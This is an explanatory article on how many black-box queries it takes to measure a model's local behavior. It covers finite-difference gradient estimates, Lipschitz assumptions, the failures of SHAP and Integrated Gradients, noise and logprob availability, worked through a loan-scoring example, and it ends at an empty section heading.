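# How many queries it takes to probe a model's local behavior from outside

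## What is a query, and what can one ask about a model's local behavior?

Black-box probing means studying a model only through its inputs and outputs. The prober picks an input, runs the model on it, records the output, and then repeats this with a slightly different input. Researchers use the method to explain single decisions, look for hidden flaws, and audit systems whose owners keep the internals private. Every run takes time or money, so it matters how many a study needs. The number ranges from a handful to more than any computer could carry out, depending mostly on what the prober wants to know.

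A bank's loan model might take ten numbers about an applicant, including income, total debt and years in the current job, and output an estimated probability between 0 and 1 that the applicant will repay. The bank lends if this score is at least 0.5. A *query* is one evaluation of the model on a chosen set of ten numbers, and n is the number of queries. A *feature* is a part of the input that the prober can vary separately, and d is the number of features. Each of the ten numbers is a feature here, but in other models a feature may be a pixel, a word or a whole passage. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the input, such as adding $500 to the applicant's debt, to see how the output responds. The *neighborhood* of an applicant is the set of inputs near hers. In the formulas, it is a box in which each feature can vary within an interval of width δ, after the prober has rescaled dollars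 and years to a common unit.

The *gradient* is the list of d slopes at one point. For this applicant, the score might rise by 0.004 per extra thousand dollars of income and fall by 0.006 per extra thousand of debt, and the gradient would list these two slopes and eight more. The slopes are exact only at that point and predict the score well only for small moves away from it.

A prober with *black-box access* sees only the model's outputs, while one with *white-box access* can also read its weights and compute its gradients and internal activations. In *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, Cai and Wunder (2024) note that safety and security concerns often rule out white-box access in practice, and that query-only methods work on any type of model without adjustment.

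The practice of counting queries comes from optimization theory. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov et al., 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes the standard framework, due to A. S. Nemirovski and D. B. Yudin. An algorithm has no formula for the function it studies and can only submit points to an "oracle", which returns local information: the value alone (a zeroth-order oracle), the value and the gradient (first order), or those two and the second derivatives (second order). The framework counts the calls to the oracle. Gasnikov and colleagues stress that the number of calls needed is meaningful only for a class of functions, because for any single function an algorithm could print the right answer without making a call. The same holds for probing a model, so a query count always depends on an assumption about what the model could be like.

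### Four questions that share a name

"Probing the loan model near this applicant" can mean four different things, and each has its own price.

The prober may want to know the slope at the applicant's exact position, meaning how fast the score changes with each feature. This is the gradient, and finding it takes about one query per feature plus one at the applicant herself, so eleven for the loan model.

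Or she may want to know what a feature contributes, which she can test by dropping it, for example by replacing the applicant's income with the average income of all applicants. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) describes the simplest version, which drops each feature in turn and so again takes one query per feature plus one. This can mislead when two features carry the same evidence. In the paper's example, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the model's log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability) from 4.5 to 2.8. That is a large loss of evidence, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, therefore work with many combinations of kept and dropped features. Ten features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations and each further feature doubles the number, so for larger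 inputs people sample some of them and accept an approximate average.

Third, one can ask whether the score changes by at least ε anywhere in the neighborhood, where the *resolution* ε is the smallest change that the prober must not miss. A single lucky query can reveal such a change, but ruling one out requires covering every point of the box, including points where several features have moved together. The number of queries needed can grow exponentially with d. Trying every combination of only five values per feature takes 9,765,625 queries for ten features and about 95 trillion for twenty.

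Finally, the prober may ask for what share of nearby inputs the bank would refuse the loan. She can estimate this by drawing nearby inputs at random and counting the refusals. About 740 draws are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of how many features the model has.

The four answers can differ sharply for the same applicant. Suppose the score is 0.8 throughout her neighborhood except in one small corner, where debt is slightly higher, job tenure is slightly shorter, and the score falls to 0.1. All ten slopes at her own position are zero. The share of refusals is perhaps one in a thousand. Dropping a feature may have no effect, or a large effect that has little to do with the corner, since the average applicant's income can lie far outside the box. Yet the score changes by 0.7 within the neighborhood. A bank would be wrong to take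 the flat gradient, though correct, as proof of a stable decision.

### Why slopes are cheap from the inside

A prober with white-box access can compute all ten slopes with only a few times the computation of a single evaluation, and the multiple would be about the same for ten million slopes. The technique is reverse-mode differentiation, called backpropagation in the neural-network literature. It works because a model is a program made up of a long series of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, each with a simple derivative. A forward pass computes the output and stores every intermediate value. A backward pass then starts from the output and computes how fast it changes with each stored value in turn.

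A product of three inputs, here 2, 3 and 5, shows the steps. The forward pass computes 2 × 3 = 6 and then 6 × 5 = 30. Going backward, the output changes 5 times as fast as the intermediate value 6, because that value is multiplied by 5. It changes 6 times as fast as the third input, so the slope for that input is 6. The intermediate value changes 3 times as fast as the first input and 2 times as fast as the second. Multiplying along the chain gives slopes of 5 × 3 = 15 for the first input and 5 × 2 = 10 for the second, both of which use the factor 5. Computing each slope from scratch would repeat such shared work, and for a product of d inputs the total work would grow with d². The backward pass uses each link between operations once, so its total work grows only with d.

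Gasnikov and colleagues credit the general theorem to work by K. V. Kim, Nesterov and B. V. Cherkassky from the mid-1980s. For a fixed set of elementary operations, there is a constant C such that if a program computes the function in T operations, C·T operations are enough to compute both the value and the entire gradient. The constant doesn't depend on d or the structure of the program. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen had proved a related result in 1983. The usual name, the *cheap gradient principle*, comes from Andreas Griewank. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces the observation behind it to Philip Wolfe in 1982.

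The literature gives several values for the constant, partly because authors count different things. Baur and Strassen's figure is 3, but it counts only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states their theorem with a factor of 5 for the size of circuits that compute polynomials. For general programs, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that it is often 4 to 5. None of these figures depends on the number of features. The method must store intermediate values for the backward pass, however, and the memory this takes is a serious constraint for large neural networks. The constant factor also does not extend to the full table of second derivatives, which by standard bounds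 takes about d times the work of one evaluation.

This doesn't help an outside prober, who has no program to run backward. Each query to the loan model gives her one number, while a gradient would give her ten. The difference is small for ten features, but a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and nudging each in turn takes 150,529 queries. With access to the program, computing the gradient takes perhaps as much work as five evaluations.

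The outsider might not need this many queries, because a single output depends on all the features at once and a clever set of queries might extract more from it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped (convex) function, in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*. They proved that an algorithm that sees only values needs about d times as many queries as the known lower bound for algorithms that see gradients, up to logarithmic factors, even if it chooses its queries at random and adapts them as it goes. Minimizing a function is a different task from measuring its slope, so the theorem is only a parallel here and does not establish how many queries probing requires.

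### What comes back from a query

So far the loan model has returned a real-valued score, which is the most convenient case because the prober can see even a shift from 0.80 to 0.79. If the bank discloses only "approve" or "refuse", the query returns a *label*, and the score can fall from 0.80 to 0.51 without changing what she sees. She learns something only when a perturbation moves the applicant across the threshold.

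Large language models add two further kinds of output. They write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary and draw one. A query may return only the *sampled text*, or it may also return *token probabilities*, which providers report as logarithms called "logprobs". With logprobs, a prober can build something close to the loan score. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes doing this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The prober asks a yes-or-no question, subtracts the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes" at the first token, and measures how much the difference changes after removing part of the context.

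Logprobs are not fully repeatable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and the logprobs fluctuated around their averages. Identical requests can run on different hardware, and other users' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic. A small difference in logprobs between two queries may therefore not be caused by the perturbation.

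Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned logprobs, and then only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) also reports that commercial services commonly cap the number at 20, though open-source software for self-hosting models can supply per-token values.

The leading closed models mostly return less. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never provided logprobs, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the corresponding request fields as "ignored". Google's Gemini models used to provide them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why they had vanished and was told that this was the intended behavior for all 3.X models. At OpenAI,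 availability depends on reasoning, the working-out that a model does before it responds. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the logprob settings from any request that uses reasoning. Developers can switch reasoning off in the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

These models return only sampled text, and the prober often cannot make it repeatable. The usual control is *temperature*, which sets how randomly each token is drawn. OpenAI's instruction covers temperature as well as logprobs, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's page on Amazon's cloud service, lists 1.0 as the only allowed value, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. To get a number, the prober can repeat a query a hundred times and record how often the answer is "refuse", which multiplies her bill by a hundred. She can also ask the model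 to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao found that, with a suitable prompt, recent GPT models' stated confidence performed better on subjective judging tasks than a standard logprob method. But earlier work found that models favor a handful of round numbers, and a score that moves in steps of five or ten hides smaller changes.

The recent "typed decision models" that Delaunay audited take a structured input and a list of permitted answers, and return a probability for each answer in a single pass, without producing any text. For counting queries, they are very close to the loan model. They also return a "confidence" figure, but Delaunay showed that it is a fixed rescaling of the top probability, so it gives the prober no extra information.

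### The Lipschitz constant, and what a guarantee covers

A query reveals the output at one point. To conclude anything about the points in between, the prober needs some limit on how irregular the model can be, and the most common one is the *Lipschitz constant* L. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of different inputs in a region:

L = max |f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y|.

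Suppose nine of the loan model's features are fixed and only income varies. The score is 0.40 for incomes up to $30,000, rises linearly to 0.70 at $40,000, and stays there. Incomes of $25,000 and $35,000 give scores of 0.40 and 0.55, a ratio of 0.015 per thousand dollars. The ratio is largest when both incomes are between $30,000 and $40,000, where it is 0.03 per thousand dollars, so L = 0.03. If the prober knows L in advance, one query at $35,000 tells her that the score at $36,000 is between 0.52 and 0.58. At a resolution of ε = 0.06, that query is enough to determine the score for every income within $2,000 of $35,000. Without a known limit, she learns nothing about the score at any other income, since it could plunge at $35,001 and recover at $35,002.

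The constant L depends on the region as well as the function. Between $20,000 and $30,000, for example, the same model has L = 0. L may also not exist. If the score jumped from 0.40 to 0.70 at exactly $30,000, the ratio of the change in score to the change in income would grow without limit as two incomes approached the jump from opposite sides. Labels always jump like this at the decision threshold. With several features, L also depends on how one measures the distance |x − y|, for instance as straight-line length or as the largest change in any single feature. Optimization theorists often apply the same condition to the gradient, which limits how fast the slopes can change.

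A worst-case guarantee holds for every function in the assumed class. When the method chooses its queries at random, Gasnikov and colleagues insist on also stating whether the expected error is at most ε, or the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − β, where β is the tolerated chance of failure. These are not equivalent, since an expected error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 0.5 in one run out of fifty.

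Similarly, the average shift over a neighborhood can be much smaller than the shift at its worst point. If the loan score shifts by 0.5 in 0.2% of the box and not at all elsewhere, the average shift is 0.001, which looks harmless. A thousand random queries would miss the bad region about 14% of the time. If the region were only a millionth of the box, they would miss it 99.9% of the time, while still giving an accurate estimate of how rare it is.

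## Why query the model directly instead of relying on gradient or Shapley attributions?

An *attribution* is a list of scores, one per feature, meant to show how much each feature contributed to an output. Free software computes attributions for almost any model, but they are not a reliable substitute for the prober's own queries. With two of the most popular methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a large positive score for income does not guarantee that a slightly higher income would help the applicant, even when the software has computed every score exactly.

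Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced *Integrated Gradients*. The method compares the input x with a *baseline* x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. For each feature, it averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies the average by the distance between the feature's two values:

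φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Suppose an applicant in the one-feature loan model earns $50,000 and the baseline is $20,000. Along the line from the baseline to the applicant, the slope is 0.03 per thousand dollars between $30,000 and $40,000, a third of the line, and zero elsewhere. The average slope is 0.01 per thousand dollars, and multiplying it by the $30,000 difference gives income an attribution of 0.30. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate this average, which is an integral along the line, with 20 to 300 gradient computations. That is easy with white-box access, but an outsider who spends eleven queries on each gradient of the ten-feature model would need between 220 and 3,300 queries.

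*SHAP* is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts with every feature unknown and reveals them one at a time, filling in those still unknown with values from other applicants. A feature's credit is the change in the average score when it is revealed, and its attribution is that credit averaged over all possible orders.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley method can disagree about very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first feature, while the Shapley method assigns 1/2 to each. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Near the input, however, small changes to the second feature clearly have no effect on the output.

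### Completeness and linearity

Despite such differences, both methods have two properties in common. The first is *completeness*, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

For SHAP, the baseline is a whole distribution of inputs, so the average output over that distribution replaces f(x′). The second property is *linearity*. If a model is a weighted sum of two functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs:

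φᵢ(a·f + b·g) = a·φᵢ(f) + b·φᵢ(g).

Both methods also give zero to any feature that the function ignores.

Completeness is attractive because it accounts for the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer could see how each feature moved the price away from the baseline. But the right-hand side of the formula contains only the outputs at x and at the baseline, which may be far from x, so completeness does not constrain how the model behaves at inputs near x.

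### How a distant change alters the attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this gap formally in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024; preprint 2022). Their construction keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

In the loan model, for example, an applicant who earns $35,000 has a score of 0.55. The baseline is again $20,000, where the score is 0.40, so income has an attribution of 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. We can then add to the model a function g that is zero above $30,000 and rises steadily as income falls below that, reaching 0.30 at $20,000. The model is unchanged near the applicant, whose score still rises by 0.03 per extra thousand dollars. But the baseline score is now 0.70, so the attribution becomes 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15.

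Because attributions are linear, adding c times g to the model changes the attribution to 0.15 − 0.30c, which can be made any number by choosing c. With several features, the same step works for each one, because adding a function of income alone doesn't change the other attributions. Requiring the score to stay between 0 and 1 limits the range, but in this example the attribution can still be positive or negative.

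Two models can therefore have the same attribution and opposite local behavior. Suppose a second model also gives 0.40 at $20,000 and 0.55 at $35,000, but its score falls by 0.03 per thousand dollars around $35,000. Every complete method attributes 0.15 to income in both models. A single query at $36,000 distinguishes them, because the first model returns 0.58 and the second returns 0.52.

The theorem limits any test that uses only the attribution. Suppose a prober uses such a test to decide whether a slightly higher income raises or lowers the score. Let p be the probability that the test returns "raises" for a particular attribution. In a rich enough class of models, some model with that attribution has a rising score and another has a falling one. The test is right with probability p on the first and 1 − p on the second, so its guaranteed success rates for rising and falling scores cannot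 add up to more than 1, the same total as flipping a weighted coin and ignoring the model.

"Rich enough" means, roughly, that the class contains piecewise linear functions with enough pieces to bend away from the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The construction doesn't work for purely linear models, because changing them anywhere changes them everywhere. It also needs the baseline to lie outside the neighborhood, to leave room for the bend. A prober could therefore avoid the problem by choosing a baseline close to the applicant's income, say $1,000 away. But with one feature, the attribution is then just the difference between two nearby outputs, which she could get with two queries and no attribution method.

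*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that attributions to whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a separate problem with correlated features, in which feature rankings change when a developer retrains the model.

### Does this happen in ordinary models?

The theorem describes the worst case over a class of models, and developers do not normally alter a credit model to make its attributions misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also give an example with polynomials, in which the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Their proof omits a term for the average of the baseline inputs, so this figure holds only when the baseline has mean zero.

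Even for a quadratic with one feature, f(x) = ax² + bx, an attribution can easily have the opposite sign from the slope at the input. Let the input be 1 and let the baseline be −2 or 2 with equal probability. The slope at the input is 2a + b. The output there is a + b and the average baseline output is 4a. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between these outputs, b − 3a. With a = b = 1, the slope is 3 and the attribution is −2. If a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the slope and attribution have opposite signs with probability 3/4.

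Bilodeau and colleagues then tested attribution methods on trained networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. They retrained a network ten times on each dataset and examined 20 examples. One task was *recourse*, finding how a person could change a feature to get a better outcome. The other was detecting *spurious features*, which influence the output but should not. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to random guessing. In some settings, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs of perturbed inputs) did better. In others, no attribution method clearly beat guessing. Nobody had designed these networks to mislead, so the experiments are better evidence about everyday use than the theorem is, but 20 examples and eight datasets cannot show how often attributions fail in general.

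A tiny model from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, makes it possible to check such a failure by hand. It has two features that are each 0 or 1. With one choice of its free parameter, the outputs are:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). As long as feature 1 stays at 1, changing feature 2 doesn't affect the output. For SHAP, the average output is 0.75 with both features unknown, 1 with only feature 1 known, 1.25 with only feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. Revealing feature 1 first raises the average by 0.25, and revealing it second lowers it by 0.25, so its attribution is 0. Revealing feature 2 first raises the average by 0.5, and revealing it second leaves it unchanged, so its attribution is 0.25. SHAP therefore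 wrongly ranks feature 2 above feature 1. Two queries that flip one feature each would have shown that the output rises to 1.5 when feature 1 changes and stays at 1 when feature 2 changes.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in models that are Lipschitz continuous and in models that can be differentiated any number of times. So even if a prober knows that a model is smooth, they cannot assume that a feature with a SHAP score of zero has no effect.

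Agreement between attribution methods is not a reliable check either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP, Integrated Gradients and simpler methods with the effects of intervening directly on features inside a model. Most of the apparent links between attributions and these effects disappeared after statistical correction, and attributions that agreed with each other were no more reliable guides to the effects.

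### Where the plain gradient works, and where it stops

The gradient is not a complete attribution, since its entries do not have to add up to an output difference. Changing the model far from the input does not change the gradient at the input, so the impossibility theorem does not apply. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does answer questions about local behavior if the neighborhood is small enough. But how small depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient alone.

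If we knew a limit on how fast the gradient changes, we could calculate how far from the applicant the slope gives reliable predictions. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, predicting the output from the slope gives an error of at most βr²/2 at distance r. This error is at most ε when r is at most √(2ε/β). With income in thousands of dollars, β = 0.001 and ε = 0.05 give a distance of 10, so the slope is reliable for incomes within $10,000 of the applicant's.

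The gradient at one point can tell us nothing about a model's behavior at other points. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some behavior, on a random sample of other inputs, that the prediction alone left possible. They prove that gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even if the size of the gradient is bounded. Any such function can be altered in a tiny region around the point being explained so that it has the reported gradient there but the same outputs at all the sampled inputs. Gradients become informative once there is also a bound on how quickly they change. Without that bound, gradients at more points don't help, because the same change can be made around any finite number of points.

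One reason the gradient fails over moderate distances is *saturation*, where the output has leveled off. The slope is zero for the applicant earning $50,000, although her income accounts for a difference of 0.30 from the baseline. Smooth functions have the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the output differs from the baseline by about 0.993, but the local gradient is only about 0.034.

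Many networks also have *kinks* because they use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the input (0, 0), where both slopes are zero. Raising either feature alone to 1.5 still gives zero, but raising both gives 1. Integrated Gradients can also miss this joint effect if the whole line from the baseline to the input lies in the flat region.

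A decision tree's output is constant within each region and jumps at the borders, so its gradient is zero at almost every input, however large the nearby jumps are. Günther and colleagues point out that a zero gradient therefore shows only that no border passes exactly through the input.

A zero slope is the weakest of several claims a prober might make about a feature. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish a feature that has no effect anywhere, one that has no effect in some neighborhood of the input, and one whose slope is zero at the input itself. For smooth functions, each claim implies the next, but no claim implies the one before it.

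Queries also need assumptions about the model. Günther and colleagues show that if the model could be any continuous function, finding one input with a different label reveals nothing about other inputs. A known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the score can change, is enough to make a queried score informative about nearby inputs. It is not enough for a gradient, because it doesn't limit how quickly the slope itself can change, so the slope reported at one point could be different one dollar away.

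### Questions that attributions do answer

Günther and colleagues regard attributions as reasonable heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. They also prove that SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, becomes informative when the depth has a known limit. An informative explanation can still mislead. The four-row model above is a tree of depth two, yet the feature that matters has a SHAP score of zero, so a reader who relied on the score would dismiss that feature.

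In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider the axioms for feature attribution too restrictive. They start from functions that are 1 in a region and 0 outside it, choose attributions for those, and build up to more complex models. With this approach, the user has to decide what a score should mean before computing it.

SHAP can also support a guarantee for questions about the whole dataset. Practitioners often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over many inputs and discard the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP score is zero at every point in the data. This can happen because SHAP evaluates the model on artificial combinations of feature values, and the outputs there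 can hide the dependence. They propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the scores, so that the average covers those combinations too. A small average then justifies discarding the feature, even if the SHAP values are only approximate.

Simple queries can also do worse than SHAP when they don't fit the question. Delaunay compared methods for identifying the words whose removal most affects a model's decision. Dropping one word at a time did worse than SHAP and LIME, which also query the model but drop words in combinations. In a medical triage example where the model was already almost certain, removing any single word changed the output by less than 0.01, and filler words rose in the ranking. The methods that used combinations ranked the three main signs of a stroke first.

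## How many queries does it take to measure the slope at one point?

To measure a slope from outside, a prober nudges one feature and sees how far the output moves. A *finite difference* is the change in output divided by the size of the nudge. The simplest kind, the forward difference, estimates the slope for feature i as

sᵢ = [f(x + h·uᵢ) − f(x)] / h,

where h is the step and uᵢ stands for one unit of feature i. All d estimates share the query at x, so the whole gradient takes d + 1 queries.

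Suppose an applicant's score is 0.55, and would be 0.55 + 0.03t − 0.0005t² if her income were t thousand dollars higher. The true slope at her position is 0.03 per thousand dollars. A step of $2,000 gives a score of 0.608, so the forward difference is 0.058/2 = 0.029. The estimate is slightly low because the curve bends downward between the two queries. If the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, is at most M in size, then a straight-line prediction over a step of size h is off by at most Mh²/2. Dividing by h gives a maximum error of Mh/2 in the slope. Here M is 0.001 and h is 2, so the bound is 0.001, which equals the actual error.

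A *central difference* takes a step in each direction:

sᵢ = [f(x + h·uᵢ) − f(x − h·uᵢ)] / 2h.

A central difference takes 2d queries for the whole gradient and doesn't use the output at x. The applicant's score is 0.608 with $2,000 more income and 0.488 with $2,000 less, so the estimated slope is (0.608 − 0.488)/4 = 0.03 per $1,000, which is exact. The curvature lowers both scores by 0.002, so it cancels in the subtraction. If the third derivative is at most M₃ in size, the remaining error is at most M₃h²/6, so halving the step h divides the bound by four instead of two.

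When the outputs are exact, the extra queries help very little. The prober can make the forward error as small as she likes by shrinking the step, and if she knows M, d + 1 queries are enough for any accuracy.

### Why d queries are not enough

Even a linear model that depends on all d of its features needs d + 1 queries. Its score, a + b₁x₁ + … + b_d·x_d, has d slopes and one constant. Each query gives one equation in these d + 1 unknowns, so d queries leave at least one combination of them undetermined.

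The free combination always involves the slopes. Some linear function g, not zero everywhere, is zero at all d queried points. It must have a nonzero slope, because a constant that is zero at one point is zero everywhere. So f and f + g give identical outputs at every queried point but have different gradients. Multiplying g by a thousand makes that difference a thousand times as large.

Choosing each query based on earlier outputs doesn't help. Suppose the model always returns 0. For any d queries the prober makes, some nonzero linear function is also 0 at all of those points. If the model were that function instead, she would see the same outputs, choose the same points and report the same gradient, which would be wrong for at least one of the two models. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the coefficients come from a normal distribution, then after d outputs at least one combination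 of slopes still has a continuous range of possible values, and the chance of guessing it exactly is zero.

The argument assumes that a slope can be any number. If the prober knew that every slope was a whole number from 0 to 999, she could raise the first feature by 1, the second by 1,000 and the third by 1,000,000, and read all three slopes off the digits of one output difference. Real outputs have too few digits to do this for many features. Reducing the number of queries is more realistic when most of the slopes are zero.

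With fewer than d differences, the prober learns only part of the gradient. Suppose a linear model's gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. Differences along N perpendicular directions then capture, on average, a fraction N/d of its squared length, and no method can recover the rest. The typical error, as a fraction of the gradient's length, is √(1 − N/d). For 100 features, 50 differences leave an error of 71%, and reducing it to 50% takes 75 differences.

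The prober can change several features at once when measuring differences. Any d directions will do if none is a combination of the others, because she can solve the d resulting equations for the slopes. This method, called *linear interpolation*, lets her reuse old queries. But directions that are nearly parallel magnify errors. If one query raises income by 1 unit and another raises income by 1 and debt by 0.1, the estimated debt slope is the difference between the two output changes divided by 0.1, so any error in either change is multiplied by ten. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, prove an error bound that includes this magnification as a factor, which is smallest when the directions are perpendicular.

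### How large should the step be?

So far a smaller step has always been better, but that changes when the outputs are inexact. Suppose each output can be wrong by up to e, perhaps because the bank rounds the score. The difference between two outputs can then be wrong by 2e, and dividing by h turns this into an error of 2e/h in the slope. Adding the error from the bend gives a total of at most

Mh/2 + 2e/h.

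The first term grows with the step h, and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at h = 2√(e/M), where the sum is 2√(Me).

If the bank reports the score to two decimals, e is 0.005. With M = 0.001, the best step is about $4,470, and the error is at most 0.0045 per thousand dollars, or 15% of the true slope of 0.03. A step of $100 would give a much worse estimate. The true score rises by 0.003, but the reported score either stays the same or jumps by 0.01, so the estimated slope is either 0 or 0.1. If the bank reported seven correct digits, with e = 0.0000001, the best step would be $20 and the error at most 0.00002.

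More queries cannot eliminate the error that rounding causes. A score can follow a sine wave of height e around 0.55, oscillating as tightly as the limit M allows, with slope √(Me) at the applicant's position. The mirror-image wave has slope −√(Me) there. If e is just under 0.005, both scores round to 0.55 at every income, so whatever slope the prober reports is off by at least √(Me) for one of them. The forward difference guarantees an error of at most twice that with a single step, so no method can improve on its guarantee by more than a factor of two, however many queries it uses.

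Central differences have the same trade-off but a lower error bound. The error is at most M₃h²/6 + e/h. This bound is smallest at h = (3e/M₃)^(1/3), where it is about 1.04·(M₃e²)^(1/3). With M₃ = 0.0001 and two-decimal rounding, the best step is about $5,300 and the error is at most 0.0014, roughly a third of the bound for forward differences. This is consistent with the sine-wave argument because the limit M₃ sets on the third derivative rules out tight ripples.

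With d features, the error in the whole gradient can be √d times the error in one slope. Berahas and colleagues can therefore guarantee a relative error of at most θ by forward differences only if the gradient's length is at least 2√(dMe)/θ. For ten features, two-decimal scores and a relative error of 50%, the gradient's length must be at least 0.028. The loan model only just qualifies, because its income slope alone is 0.03.

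All these formulas depend on M and e, which an outside prober rarely knows. Overestimating them raises the length below which the guarantee fails. Halving the step and repeating the differences is a reasonable check. If the estimate changes a lot, one of the two errors dominated it. A stable estimate is encouraging but doesn't prove that the function is smooth between the queries.

*Interpolation-Based Gradient-Error Bounds for Use in Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions* (2025) uses the same two error terms, bending and measurement noise, to derive rules for placing queries. Given the points already queried, the bound on each term limits where a new point can go if the gradient error is to stay below a chosen level.

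### Random noise

Noise that differs from one run to the next is easier to deal with than rounding, because it averages out. But the averaging can be very expensive. Let each output have independent noise with variance σ², and let the prober query both ends of a forward difference R times. The average squared error of her slope is then at most

M²h²/4 + 2σ²/(Rh²).

With the best step, the mean squared error is √2·Mσ/√R. Reducing the typical error to η therefore takes R = 2σ²M²/η⁴ repeats at each point. The fourth power appears because a more accurate slope needs both a smaller step and more repeats, and the smaller step amplifies the effect of noise on the estimate.

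Suppose the loan score fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.01. Measuring the income slope to within 10% (η = 0.003) then takes about three repeats at each point, while measuring it to within 1% takes about 25,000.

Central differences reduce the fourth power to a third. Lam, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Minimax Efficient Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators Using Black-Box Function Evaluations*, worked out the best possible accuracy for functions with a limit on the third derivative. For one feature and n queries in total, the smallest squared error that a method can guarantee is

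(3·M₃²·σ⁴/16)^(1/3) · n^(−2/3),

and central differences with the right step achieve it exactly. Their competitors here are all methods that take a weighted sum of the outputs. Allowing any method at all, central differences are still within a constant factor of the best for one feature, and within a factor that grows as a power of d for more. With M₃ = 0.0001, the formula gives about 160 queries for the income slope at 1% accuracy, against nearly 50,000 by forward differences. The best step is about $3,200.

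Smoother functions need even fewer queries. With four points instead of two, a prober can also cancel the error from the third derivative. *Gradient-free stochastic optimization of derivatives under strong convexity* (Akhavan, Louati and Tsybakov, 2026) uses randomly sized steps, with weights chosen to cancel as many error terms as the function's smoothness allows. If k is the order of the first term that does not cancel, the remaining error is proportional to h^(k−1), and balancing it against the noise gives a query count proportional to η^(−2k/(k−1)). The exponent is 4 for k = 2 (the forward case), 3 for k = 3 (the central case) and 2.5 for k = 5. As k grows, it approaches 2, the usual exponent for averaging noise. However, few people who audit a model from outside could justify assuming five bounded derivatives.

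A prober can sometimes remove much of the noise instead of averaging it out. If the randomness comes from a seed she controls, as in many simulations, she can query both points with the same seed, and much of the noise cancels when she subtracts the results. *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (Bollapragada, Karamanli and Wild, 2024) builds its method on this technique, called "common random numbers". Commercial language models seldom let the prober control the seed, so the randomness in their sampled text takes many queries to average out.

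### Moving all the features at once

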